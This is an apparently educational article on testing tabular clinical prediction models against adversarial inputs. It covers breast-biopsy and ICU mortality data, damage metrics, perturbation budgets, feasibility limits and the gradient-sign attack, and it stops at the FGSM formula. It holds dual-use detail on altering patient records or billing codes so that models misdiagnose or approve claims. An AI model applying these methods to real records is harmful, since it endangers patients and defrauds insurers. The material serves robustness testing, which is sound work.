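# Testing clinical prediction models against adversarial inputs: gradient-sign and boundary attacks on tabular medical data

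## Clinical prediction models, their data and the attacker

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's recorded measurements to estimate, for example, whether a tumor is malignant or whether the patient will die in hospital. A tabular clinical model takes those measurements as a single row of numbers, like a row in a spreadsheet. An adversarial input is a row that somebody has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Testing a model against adversarial inputs means making such alterations and measuring how much they worsen its predictions.

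Here is an invented case. A model reads three measurements of the cell nuclei in a breast biopsy: the mean texture (how much the gray level varies), the "worst" area (the average of the three largest values in the image) and the "worst" smoothness (how much the radius varies locally, again averaged over the three largest values). It computes

$$z = 0.01\,(\text{area} - 800) + 0.2\,(\text{texture} - 20) + 50\,(\text{smoothness} - 0.130)$$

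and turns $z$ into a probability of malignancy, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a patient with area 820, texture 20.5 and smoothness 0.132, $z$ is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 and $p$ is 0.60, so the answer is malignant. Now lower the three values to 790, 20.0 and 0.130. $z$ falls to −0.1, $p$ falls to 0.475, and the answer is benign. No edit is larger than 4% of the value it changes, and all six numbers lie well inside the ranges that *Breast cancer wisconsin (diagnostic) dataset*, a data description from the scikit-learn software library, lists for real biopsies.

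If a clinician acts on the second answer, a patient with cancer may go home untreated. Similarly, a triage patient whose predicted risk of death is pushed below a cutoff may wait longer for care. The patient in the example started close to the cutoff, which made the prediction easier to change, but models are most useful in such borderline cases. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about medical images and adds that tampering is hardest to catch in these cases because experts themselves disagree about the right answer.

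### What the model takes in and puts out

The model is a function that takes a row $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a risk between 0 and 1. A threshold turns the risk into a class. The usual default is 0.5, though a hospital that considers missed cancers worse than unnecessary follow-ups would set it lower. Moving the threshold changes which patients have predicted risks close to it.

Four types of model are relevant here. Logistic regression, the model in the example, multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. A random forest trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and averages their outputs. Each tree is a sequence of yes/no questions such as "is the worst area above 880?". Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost is a common implementation) also combine many trees, but training adds them one at a time, each correcting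 errors left by the earlier ones. A small neural network passes the row through a few layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear function between them.

Logistic regression and neural networks have usable gradients, but the two kinds of tree model do not. The gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes as each measurement changes, so an attacker can use it to work out which way to change each one. A tree's output stays flat until some value crosses a cutoff and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who wants a gradient has to get it from a surrogate model, a differentiable stand-in for the trees. This is common in practice, and four of the six clinical models that AI agents audited in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) consist of trees.

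### The data

The Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC) dataset contains 569 biopsies, 357 benign and 212 malignant, according to its creators' documentation, *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)* (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1995). A surgeon draws cells from a breast mass with a fine needle, and software measures ten properties of the nuclei in a digitized image of the sample: radius, texture, perimeter, area, smoothness, compactness, concavity, number of concave points, symmetry and fractal dimension. The dataset records the mean over the image, the standard error and the "worst" value of each property, which makes 30 features. There are no missing values. The public download page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995), lists the same number of cases and features.

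The WDBC dataset is easy to classify. Wolberg and colleagues report that a single plane through the 30-dimensional space separates the two classes completely. A plane through only three features (the three in the example above) reached an estimated accuracy of 97.5% in repeated tenfold cross-validation, and by November 1995 that classifier had correctly diagnosed 176 consecutive new patients. The three WDBC models that Eniolade audits all have near-perfect scores on unchanged records, so only their performance under attack can distinguish them. The dataset is also small. Eniolade holds out 114 biopsies for testing, so each biopsy accounts for almost a percentage point of accuracy.

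People confuse WDBC with an older dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992). The older set has 699 cases and nine features, each a whole-number grade from 1 to 10 for something like clump thickness, with some values missing. The confusion is understandable because the same surgeon, William Wolberg, supplied both, and UCI's page for the older set lists the newer set's data file among its downloads. OpenML, another public repository, also links to the older set's page as the source of Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic) Data Set (WDBC)* (1995). A robustness result that mentions 699 patients or nine features is about the older data, and its numbers do not apply to WDBC. Adding 0.15 to a whole-number grade produces a value that the older dataset could never contain, whereas the same change to one of WDBC's continuous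 measurements might be a real change in a nucleus.

The larger and messier intensive care task is to predict whether a patient admitted to the intensive care unit (ICU) will die in hospital. Its data come from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Eniolade uses 57,839 records for training and 12,395 for testing, with eight features: heart rate, respiratory rate, blood oxygen saturation, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, temperature, age and sex. These features are in standard-deviation units (the value minus the feature's mean, divided by its standard deviation), whereas Eniolade attacks the WDBC features in their raw units, so an edit of 0.05 in one dataset is not directly comparable to an edit of 0.15 in the other. Researchers need credentials from PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC-IV, so these results are harder for outsiders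 to repeat than the WDBC ones. The WiDS data (some papers write WIDS) are another set of ICU records labeled with survival and serve as a benchmark in work on tabular robustness.

### Measuring the damage

Papers in this field often report three numbers, which can support different conclusions. An invented example has six patients, three with malignant tumors and three with benign ones, and a threshold of 0.5.

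| Patient | Truth | Risk before attack | Risk after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B | malignant | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| C | malignant | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D | benign | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| E | benign | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| F | benign | 0.10 | 0.20 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. There are nine malignant–benign pairs. Before the attack, the model orders eight of them correctly, missing only C against D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. After the attack, it orders five correctly and the AUROC is 0.56, so the AUROC drop is 0.33. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, but an attack can cause a lower one, reaching 0 if the model ranks every positive case below every negative one.

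Robust accuracy is the share of cases that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit on the edits. Before the attack, the model classifies five of the six cases correctly (all but D). Afterwards, it classifies only A, E and F correctly, so robust accuracy is 3/6, or 50%.

Attack success rate is the share of initially correct cases that the attack turns into errors. The model classified five of the six patients correctly and the attack flipped B and C, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%. D does not count because the model already had D wrong. Dividing by all six patients would give 33% for the same attack, so rates from two papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator. If the attack never corrects an error by accident, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, here 5/6 × 3/5 = 3/6.

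AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, regardless of the threshold. If an attack lowered every patient's predicted risk by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but patients just above the threshold would change class. Accuracy can also stay nearly constant while AUROC falls. Finlayson and colleagues pasted pieces of other X-rays onto chest films as a crude control condition. Their classifier's accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.1%, but its AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, which is close to guessing. This is probably because films without a collapsed lung far outnumbered films with one, so a model could stay accurate while ranking patients almost at random. Deaths are also a minority of ICU outcomes, so accuracy alone can be misleading for a mortality model too.

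### Who could change a record, and what they would know

These attacks change a record at prediction time and leave the model unchanged. Poisoning changes the training records so that training produces a faulty model. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) collects "success rates" for poisoning, but these measure how often a planted trigger works, which is a different quantity from the one above.

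Many people can enter or change a patient's data before a model uses it. A nurse charts a respiratory rate, a laboratory system passes on a result, a coder fills in the billing fields, and an administrator can write to the database. Abtahi considers insiders with routine access the most realistic threat, including pathology staff, record-keeping personnel, data analysts and research coordinators. That list concerns data poisoning, but several of these people also handle the records on which a working model makes its predictions. Access to the record matters more than access to the software, because an attacker can supply the model's input without breaking into the model.

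The available attacks depend on what the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients directly. One who sees only the risk scores can change one input value at a time and measure how the score changes. If only the final class (benign or malignant) is visible, the attacker has to search for the point where the class changes.

Keeping a model's weights secret gives it only limited protection. Finlayson and colleagues attacked three image classifiers, for eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, and with full access to the models they reduced accuracy to 0% on all three. When they instead built the attacks on a separately trained copy of each model, accuracy fell to 0.01% on the eye images, 15.1% on the chest films and 37.9% on the skin images. Each copy had the same architecture as its target, however, so this attacker still knew a good deal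 about the model. An attacker also has far fewer values to change in a row of eight vital signs than in an image with many thousands of pixels.

### What an attacker would gain

The best-known argument about attackers' motives is in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a policy article in *Science* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues. They argue that American health care providers and insurers already compete over the information submitted in claims. Providers want claims paid, while insurers want to limit what they pay and increasingly use machine learning to decide. Providers respond by shaping what they submit. Some of this is plain fraud, which the article calls a $250 billion industry, and some is upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one performed.

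The article's most telling example uses only codes that are true of the patient. On its website, the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors treating patients with obesity to enter the component conditions of metabolic syndrome rather than the code for the syndrome itself, because insurers tend to reject that code alongside obesity. In the article's hypothetical record, a claim with codes for metabolic syndrome, unspecified heart disease and obesity is rejected. The claim is accepted when codes for hypertension, high cholesterol and high triglycerides replace the one for metabolic syndrome and the other two stay the same. An attack algorithm would only automate the search for such combinations.

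One hypothetical attacker in the article is a doctor motivated by a patient's needs rather than greed. The doctor is certain that the patient needs an opioid that an insurer's risk model would refuse, and enters whatever codes will get it approved. A drug company might adjust readings from wearable devices after treatment so that a borderline trial comes out positive. In the 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues add an insurer, which could nudge mildly positive cases below the threshold to avoid paying for surgery.

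The *Science* article proposes storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the data at the moment of capture, so that investigators can detect later changes. This would expose a lab value edited in the database, but not a value entered falsely in the first place or a selective choice of true codes. Finlayson and colleagues do not ask regulators to hold back vulnerable models, since a delay might harm patients more than the attacks would.

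According to the *Science* article, more sophisticated attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context" in 2019. There appears to be no publicly documented attack of this kind on a deployed tabular clinical model since then, and Abtahi describes the scenarios in the 2026 poisoning paper as "not documented incidents". This is only mildly reassuring, because a flipped prediction looks like any other wrong prediction. Eniolade also claims that hospitals deploy these models without formal adversarial testing, so it is not clear who would notice an attack. Eniolade credits the *Science* article with showing attacks on genomics and clinical risk models, but the experiments behind it were on the three image classifiers, and its billing-code examples are illustrations.

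### Is the attacker worth worrying about?

One objection to adversarial testing is that someone who can edit a patient's record has simpler ways to do harm than computing a perturbation. They could change the diagnosis field, delete an allergy, or swap in another patient's results.

For images, Finlayson and colleagues have a decent answer to this objection. X-rays and retinal photographs are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so software could recognize a swapped image, while a subtle perturbation leaves the patient's identity intact. The answer is weaker for tables, because eight vital signs do not identify anyone and a swapped row might pass unless it clashed with the patient's age, sex or earlier readings. The objection is therefore strong in the case of a malicious editor of a biopsy row, who could just as well falsify the report. It is much weaker in billing, where the attacker wants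 to keep each field truthful and the insurer's software checks for crude falsification.

The other reply is that, even without an attacker, the same test measures how sensitive a model is to ordinary error. Blood pressure cuffs slip, thermometers drift, and two operators outline the same cell nucleus slightly differently. If no combination of edits up to a certain size can change a patient's predicted class, measurement errors within that limit cannot change it either.

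If an attack that finds the worst combination of edits fails, accidental errors no larger than those edits won't change the prediction either. But a successful attack is little evidence of how often accidental errors would change it. Suppose each of the three biopsy measurements in the opening example is off by exactly the size of its edit, up or down at random. Of the eight possible combinations, only the one with all three down flips the diagnosis. With the eight ICU features, the chance that random errors all point in the attacker's preferred direction is 1 in 256; with the 30 WDBC features, it is about one in a billion. These figures are too optimistic for some patients, because a diagnosis close enough to the threshold will flip with fewer errors in that direction, and a badly calibrated instrument pushes its errors the same way every time. Finlayson and colleagues say of images that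 adversarial noise has almost no chance of arising by accident, and that its existence does not make a model unreliable in ordinary use. A tester who cares about ordinary error should also add random noise of the same size and report that result next to the attack result.

Researchers have mostly studied accidental input changes and deliberate attacks separately. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) sorted 274 studies and found eight meanings of "robustness", including resistance to accidental input changes, deliberate attacks, missing data, wrong labels and patients from a different hospital. Accidental changes were the most common topic, at 27% of the 526 combinations of medical field, data, model and concept that the review counted. Attacks appeared only in work on deep learning, and about 90% of that work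 used images. Balendran and colleagues think this is because an attack is supposed to leave the input looking the same to a human, which makes sense for a scan but is hard to define for a row of numbers. The review found no adversarial studies of logistic regression or tree models, which hospitals can run on a few vital signs.

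## Setting the size and limits of a perturbation

An attacker who can change a record without limit can flip any useful model's prediction, because a useful model has to respond to large enough changes in a patient's measurements. Such a flip isn't a flaw in the model, so a robustness test needs a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attack may make.

Image researchers choose ε so that the change is too small for a person to see. Pixels share one scale, usually 0 to 255, and anyone can compare two pictures. Features in a table do not share a scale, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) points out that they are not interchangeable as pixels are and that it takes an expert to tell whether a row looks altered.

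Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that "imperceptible" has no clear meaning for tabular data. Their example is a fraud detector that reads the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. It is hard to say whether changing $200 to $201, or an Android phone to an iPhone, is perceptible, and the answer doesn't matter to a fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector. In a medical record, any reader can see the edited value, so the relevant test is whether they would doubt it.

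### Three ways to add up a change

Write $\delta_j$ for the change to feature $j$. The usual budgets differ in how they combine these changes:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_j |\delta_j|$$

An L∞ budget caps the change to each feature separately, so the attack can move all of them by the full ε. An L2 budget caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered records. An L1 budget caps the sum of the absolute changes, so a larger change to one feature leaves less for the others. The gradient-sign attack uses an L∞ budget and moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the model's loss.

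The same budget $\varepsilon$ allows very different changes in the score under the three norms. For logistic regression with weights $w_j$, an attack can move the score $z$ by at most $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$ under L∞, $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$ under L2 and $\varepsilon\max_j|w_j|$ under L1. With 30 features of equal weight $w$, these limits are $30\varepsilon w$, about $5.5\varepsilon w$ and $\varepsilon w$. The L∞ limit also grows as features are added, so at equal weights the 30 WDBC features allow almost four times as much movement as the eight ICU features.

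### Raw units and standard deviations

All three formulas ignore the features' units. The edit in the opening three-feature example lowered area by 30, texture by 0.5 and smoothness by 0.002. Its L∞ size is 30, its L2 size is 30.004 and its L1 size is 30.502. The texture and smoothness changes add little to these sizes, although they account for two-fifths of the drop in $z$.

An L∞ budget in raw units has the opposite problem, because it lets every feature change by up to the same number. Eniolade's audit attacks WDBC at ε = 0.15 in raw units. The table compares this limit with the spread of three features across the 569 biopsies and the ranges in scikit-learn's description of the dataset.

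| Feature | Observed range | Standard deviation | 0.15 in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean area | 143.5 to 2,501 | 352 | 0.0004 |
| Mean smoothness | 0.053 to 0.163 | 0.014 | about 11 |
| Mean fractal dimension | 0.050 to 0.097 | 0.007 | about 21 |

The perturbation budget is negligible for area, but for smoothness and fractal dimension it is larger than the entire observed range. A full-size change to either of these two features, up or down, therefore moves every patient's value outside that range.

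In the three-feature model, an edit of 0.15 to each feature moves $z$ by 0.0015 through area, 0.03 through texture and 7.5 through smoothness. The patient's risk falls from 0.60 to 0.0008, but the smoothness value is now −0.018, which is impossible because smoothness measures local variation in radius and cannot be negative. A tree model that splits mostly on area would look almost immune to the same attack, while one that splits on smoothness would look fragile, even if the two classified unchanged records equally well. The resulting robustness score therefore depends partly on the units of each feature. A raw budget of 0.5 for temperature allows a change of 0.5 °C if the hospital records Celsius, but only 0.28 °C if it records Fahrenheit.

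The standard remedy is to measure each feature's perturbation in standard deviations, as the audit does for its ICU data with ε = 0.05. The next table converts that limit to clinical units, using round standard deviations for each vital sign in an ICU population (assumed for illustration, not taken from MIMIC-IV).

| Vital sign | Assumed standard deviation | 0.05 standard deviations | Usual charting step |
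|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 18 beats/min | 0.9 beats/min | 1 beat/min |
| Systolic pressure | 22 mmHg | 1.1 mmHg | 1 mmHg |
| Diastolic pressure | 15 mmHg | 0.75 mmHg | 1 mmHg |
| Temperature | 0.7 °C | 0.035 °C | 0.1 °C |

These edits are so small that, if the record holds single charted readings, only systolic pressure can change. The smallest possible edit to each of the other three variables exceeds its budget, though averages over several readings can change by fractions of a unit. Surviving this attack is therefore very weak evidence that a model is robust. Measured in standard deviations, the budget for smoothness in the WDBC test is over 200 times the budget for heart rate in the ICU test, although the stated values, 0.15 and 0.05, differ only by a factor of three.

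Min-max scaling is the other common choice. It maps a feature's smallest observed value to 0 and its largest to 1, so ε is a fraction of the range. An ε of 0.3 then allows a change of 707 in mean area, or two standard deviations. A single outlier, or a missing value entered as zero, stretches the range and allows larger changes to that feature for every patient.

### Records that could belong to a patient

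Even a well-scaled budget permits nonsensical changes to a patient's record. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from its Diabetes dataset. An attack called LowProFool got the model to predict diabetes by changing a patient's age from 24 to 41.74 years, glucose from 86 to 199 mg/dL, body mass index (BMI) from 30.2 to 67.1 and insulin from 71 to 30.8.

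A feasible perturbation leaves a record that could still describe a real patient, and this perturbation breaks several limits. No treatment or measurement error changes a patient's age, and a model that takes age in whole years should never receive a value of 41.74. He and colleagues call BMIs of this size unrealistic. Less obviously, they note that the blood result of 199 is just under the level that indicates diabetes, so a doctor who saw the new record would be worried too. The model's new answer would be reasonable if the blood sample had really given 199, and is an error only because somebody forged the number.

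The limits for each feature should include any value that a living patient can have and the device can record. He et al. take most of their limits for the Diabetes data from clinical reference values, such as 16 to 166 for insulin, and count an edited value outside them as infeasible. That is too strict for a hospital, where abnormal values are common and matter most. If testers allowed only normal blood pressures, an ICU model would never be tested on a patient in shock.

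Categories need different treatment because they have no in-between values. Software often stores a category as a set of 0/1 columns, one per option (one-hot encoding), and exactly one column must be 1. A budget of 0.05 standard deviations would let an attack move the sex column about 2.5% of the way from female to male, giving it a value that no valid patient record could contain.

Relations between features are the hardest limits to write down. In WDBC, radius, perimeter and area all describe the same nuclei. A round nucleus with a radius of 14 has an area of about 616. If an attack raises the radius and lowers the area by half a standard deviation each, the radius becomes 15.8 and the area becomes 440, although a round nucleus of that radius would have an area near 780. A gradient-sign attack can easily do this because it picks each feature's direction separately. The "worst" value of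 a property must also be at least as large as its mean. Systolic pressure must likewise exceed diastolic, but a shift of one standard deviation in the wrong direction on each turns 105/80 into 83/95.

Published definitions are not always safe to use as constraints. The UCI Machine Learning Repository defines compactness as perimeter²/area − 1.0, and scikit-learn's *Toy datasets* repeats the formula. A tester who enforced it literally would reject every patient in the dataset. A circle has the lowest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area, 4π or about 12.6, so the formula can't give less than about 11.6, but the recorded mean compactness never exceeds 0.345. Dividing the ratio by 4π before subtracting 1 gives values of about the right size. The relation is still only approximate, because each feature is an average over many nuclei and the ratio of two averages is not generally the average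 of the ratios. A tester should fit such a relation on real records and allow as much scatter as those records show.

### Keeping an attack inside the limits

Clipping is the simplest method. After each step, the attack resets any value beyond a feature's minimum or maximum to that limit. Clipping guarantees that each value is possible by itself, but not that the combination is. LowProFool clips to the range in the data, which probably explains why it gave two Diabetes patients the same glucose, 199, and the same BMI, 67.1. Similarly, in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, the DeepFool attack turned two men aged 80 and 83 with no prior offenses into 18-year-olds with 38 priors, but left one of them in the age category "Greater than 45".

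Masking sets the edit to zero for features that must not change, such as age and sex. The mask has to cover every column that carries the same information, or the attack may change an age category without changing the age. Without a mask, it is largely luck whether an attack leaves fixed features unchanged. He and colleagues attacked 6,513 records from the Adult census data through a neural network, and DeepFool changed race in 648 of them, sex in 345 and marital status in 1,096. No safeguard stopped their gradient-sign attack from changing these features, but it changed none of them, probably because an edit of at most 0.3 can't move a 0/1 column past the halfway point.

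Projection replaces a forbidden record with the nearest permitted one and can handle several features jointly. It works well when the permitted set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted records stays inside the set. Sets of whole numbers or categories are not convex, so testers usually round at the end, which can push the perturbation over its budget or reverse the change in the model's prediction. Projection can also produce an implausible record if the rules are too loose. If the only requirement is that systolic pressure be no lower than diastolic, the nearest permitted record to 83/95 is 89/89, which would mean the patient has no pulse. Requiring a realistic minimum gap between the two pressures would prevent this.

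Some limits are easier to impose as penalties than as strict rules. A penalty lowers the attack's objective for each violation, so the attack produces a violation only when the gain outweighs the penalty. How often this happens depends on the weight the tester chooses for the penalty.

A search can also avoid infeasible records from the start. Kireev and colleagues treat each feasible record as a point in a network, linked to the records that differ from it in one feature, and the attack moves only along these links. This takes thousands of model queries per record and a coarse grid for continuous features, which may miss some successful edits. Other researchers have built constraints into gradient attacks. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of five attacks on 11 datasets, describes one such method, Constrained Adaptive PGD. Work on the WiDS data also includes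 constrained attacks. Whatever the method, the tester should check each final record after rounding and count an infeasible one as a failed attack.

### What counts as small

Measuring a perturbation in standard deviations is convenient, but standard deviations reflect how much patients differ from each other, which may have little to do with whether anyone would notice the change. Ballet and colleagues add a useful comparison, the distance from each record to its nearest neighbor in the data. A perturbation larger than the distance between two real patients is hard to call small.

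Sparsity, the number of features that an attack changes, matters when the attacker has to make each change separately, as when someone falsifying a chart overwrites both the heart rate and the blood pressure. It is a poor guide in WDBC, because software computes all ten properties of a nucleus from the image and its outline. Redrawing the outline changes radius, perimeter and area together, so a row in which only the area has changed is less believable than one in which all three have.

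LowProFool, which Ballet and colleagues designed, weighs each edit by how closely an expert would look at that feature. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,t) + \lambda\,\|v \odot \delta\|_2$$

where the first term is low when the model predicts the wrong class $t$ that the attacker wants. The second multiplies each edit by the feature's importance $v_j$ and takes the L2 size of the result, and λ sets the balance between the two. The attack takes repeated gradient steps, clips after each one, and keeps the successful record with the smallest weighted edit. For $v_j$, Ballet and colleagues use the strength of the linear correlation between the feature and the outcome.

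LowProFool was tested on neural networks trained on four credit datasets, with 250 test records each. It changed the prediction about 95% of the time on three datasets and 86% on the fourth. Its edits were on average 1.7 times as long as those of DeepFool, which looks for the shortest path to the other class. After weighting, its edits were smaller than DeepFool's, as little as 60% of the size on one dataset. On three datasets, the edits were also much smaller than the distance to the nearest neighbor, but on the Australian credit data the weighted edit was four times that distance.

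LowProFool's weak point is that it uses correlation in place of expert judgment, and no experts looked at the altered applications. This could fail badly for medical data. Fever and hypothermia are both dangerous, so temperature may have almost no linear correlation with death. LowProFool would then treat a large change in temperature as hard to notice, even though any nurse would notice it.

Kireev and colleagues limit a perturbation by its cost to the attacker instead of by how noticeable it is. Each change to a feature has a price, increases and decreases can have different prices, and ε is the most that the attacker will spend. In a second version, the budget depends on what the attacker stands to gain from each record. They tested the attack on a set of about 600,000 card transactions, where a budget in dollars is meaningful to a bank. The attacker could change the card type, email domain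 and device. Averaged over three kinds of model, the attack succeeded in 45% of cases with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit.

The approach fits medical billing well because claims have dollar values, but it is harder to apply to a bedside chart. Once someone can overwrite a heart rate, typing 120 takes no more effort than typing 92 and differs only in the greater risk of discovery. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from discovery from the attacker's gain, but that requires an estimate of how often hospital staff catch false entries. They acknowledge that their defenses depend on the defender's estimates of the attacker's costs and budget. A lower bound on the costs is enough, because a model that withstands an attack at a low cost also withstands it at a higher one.

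For clinical data, the best default limit is probably measurement error. It has a natural unit for each feature, and repeating the measurement could not expose an edit within the device's error. The usual accuracy standard for automatic blood pressure cuffs tolerates an average error of up to 5 mmHg, several times what 0.05 standard deviations allows. WDBC records a standard error for every property, which can serve as a rough guide. These standard errors average about 40 for area and 0.007 for smoothness. They are in the right units, but they reflect variation among nuclei rather than error in drawing the outlines, so a repeat measurement by a second operator would be better. Measurement error does not limit a determined forger, for whom cost is the better guide.

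### How close real attacks stay

The 2024 study by He and colleagues compares several of these measures on the same attacks. They trained logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and a small neural network on 80% of each of five datasets, then attacked records from the remaining 20%. Two of the datasets are medical: WDBC, which the study calls Breast Cancer, and Diabetes, which has eight measurements for each of 768 patients.

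Two of the five attacks had a budget of 0.3 per feature: the gradient-sign attack and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated smaller steps and projects back into the budget after each. DeepFool, LowProFool and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack had no cap and searched for small edits that change the class. Besides distance and sparsity, the study measures *deviation*, $\sqrt{\delta V^{-1}\delta^T}$, where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the data, so that an edit that goes against the usual correlations counts as larger. Its *sensitivity* measure divides each edit by the feature's standard deviation. The study judges fixed features, valid values and relations between features from the altered records instead of a formula. These are the results for logistic regression:

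| Data | Attack | Success | L2 | L∞ | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | Gradient-sign, PGD | 96.9% | 1.53 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 1.99 |
| Breast Cancer | C&W | 90.6% | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Breast Cancer | DeepFool | 98.4% | 1.70 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.86 |
| Breast Cancer | LowProFool | 98.4% | 1.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Diabetes | Gradient-sign, PGD | 75.0% | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.69 |
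| Diabetes | C&W | 75.0% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Diabetes | DeepFool | 78.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Diabetes | LowProFool | 75.8% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 1.35 |

The Diabetes model is almost certainly no more robust than the Breast Cancer model, despite its lower attack success rates. The success rate is the share of all attacked records that end up with a wrong prediction. If an attack flips every prediction, the correct ones become wrong and the wrong ones become correct, so the success rate equals the model's clean accuracy. That accuracy was 98.2% on Breast Cancer and 76.6% on Diabetes, close to most of the success rates in the table, so the attacks probably flipped nearly every prediction on both datasets.

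The Breast Cancer rates are also all multiples of 1/64, so they appear to have been calculated from 64 records, although the test set had 114 biopsies. With 64 records, rates of 96.9% and 98.4% differ by one biopsy.

The distances depend heavily on the attack. C&W and DeepFool both search for a small edit, but against the same breast cancer model DeepFool's edits were almost four times as long as C&W's. C&W's success rate was somewhat lower, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. The length of a successful edit is only an upper bound on the patient's distance from the other class, because a better search may find a shorter one. Against the linear support vector classifier, C&W succeeded on only 4.7% of breast cancer records while the other four attacks reached 98.4%, so a tester who had run only C&W would have called that model robust.

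On average, each attack changed nearly all of the 30 breast cancer features and at least seven of the eight diabetes features, so none was sparse.

The study gives no unit for its budget of 0.3. *TabAttackBench*, by the same lead author, scales features to the range 0 to 1, and if the earlier study did too, 0.3 is 30% of each feature's range. The sensitivity figures fit this. The study's formula adds up the edits over all features, measured in standard deviations. On a 0-to-1 scale no standard deviation can exceed 0.5, so moving 30 features by 0.3 would give a sum of at least 18. The reported 1.99 must then be an average per feature, which means the gradient-sign attack moved the typical breast cancer measurement by about two standard deviations. For BMI in the Diabetes data, 30% of the range is 15 to 20 points, depending on whether the zeros that mark missing values count as the minimum.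 A near-perfect success rate at that budget is weak evidence about the effect of small errors or subtle tampering.

*TabAttackBench* tries eight budgets from 0 to 1 and selects the one at which the success rate levels off, which for the gradient-sign attack on Breast Cancer was again 0.3. This is a fair way to compare attacks at full strength, but a bad way to judge a model, because it chooses the budget by how well the attack works. Even the benchmark's gentlest attacks, C&W and DeepFool, produced breast cancer records that He and colleagues classified as statistical outliers 67% to 93% of the time.

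### Choosing and stating ε

A tester can avoid most of these problems by fixing the budget before running any attack:

1. Decide what the test is for. Measurement error is the right basis for a question about everyday reliability, and the attacker's access and costs for one about fraud.
2. Write a limit for each feature in its clinical unit, such as 5 mmHg, and give age, sex and other fixed features a limit of zero.
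3. Divide every changeable feature by its own limit before attacking. Standard L∞ software with ε = 1 then allows exactly the intended edits.
4. List the valid ranges, recording steps and relations between features, and confirm that the real training records satisfy them. A rule that rejects real patients is wrong.
5. Run several multiples of the budget, for example 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, along with random noise of the same size. A curve shows where the model starts to fail, which a single ε can't.
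6. Check the final records after rounding, and report how many successful attacks were infeasible.

The results should be reported with enough detail about the budget for a reader to reconstruct it without the code. For an ICU model, the description might read "L∞ budget; heart rate ±3 beats/min, respiratory rate ±2 breaths/min, oxygen saturation ±2 points, blood pressures ±5 mmHg, temperature ±0.2 °C; age and sex fixed; values rounded to charted precision; systolic at least 10 mmHg above diastolic." With the spreads assumed earlier, the limits for heart rate, blood pressure and temperature are 0.17 to 0.33 standard deviations, or roughly three to seven times the budget of 0.05.

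## Running a gradient-sign attack

After setting a budget, a tester needs to find a harmful change that fits within it. The gradient-sign attack, usually known as FGSM (fast gradient sign method), requires the least computation because it calculates one gradient per record and takes one step. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced it for image classifiers in 2015.

The attack tries to raise the model's loss, a number that is small when the model gives the true class a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. With two classes, the usual loss is

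$$J(x,y) = -y\ln p(x) - (1-y)\ln\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)$$

where $p(x)$ is the predicted risk and $y$ is 1 for a positive case (a malignant tumor, or a death) and 0 for a negative one. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is approximately

$$J(x+\delta,\,y) \approx J(x,y) + \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j, \qquad g_j = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j}$$

Because an L∞ budget limits each $\delta_j$ separately, the attack can maximize each term of the sum by itself. The best choice is ε when $g_j$ is positive and −ε when it is negative. This gives the whole attack in one formula:

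$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$$

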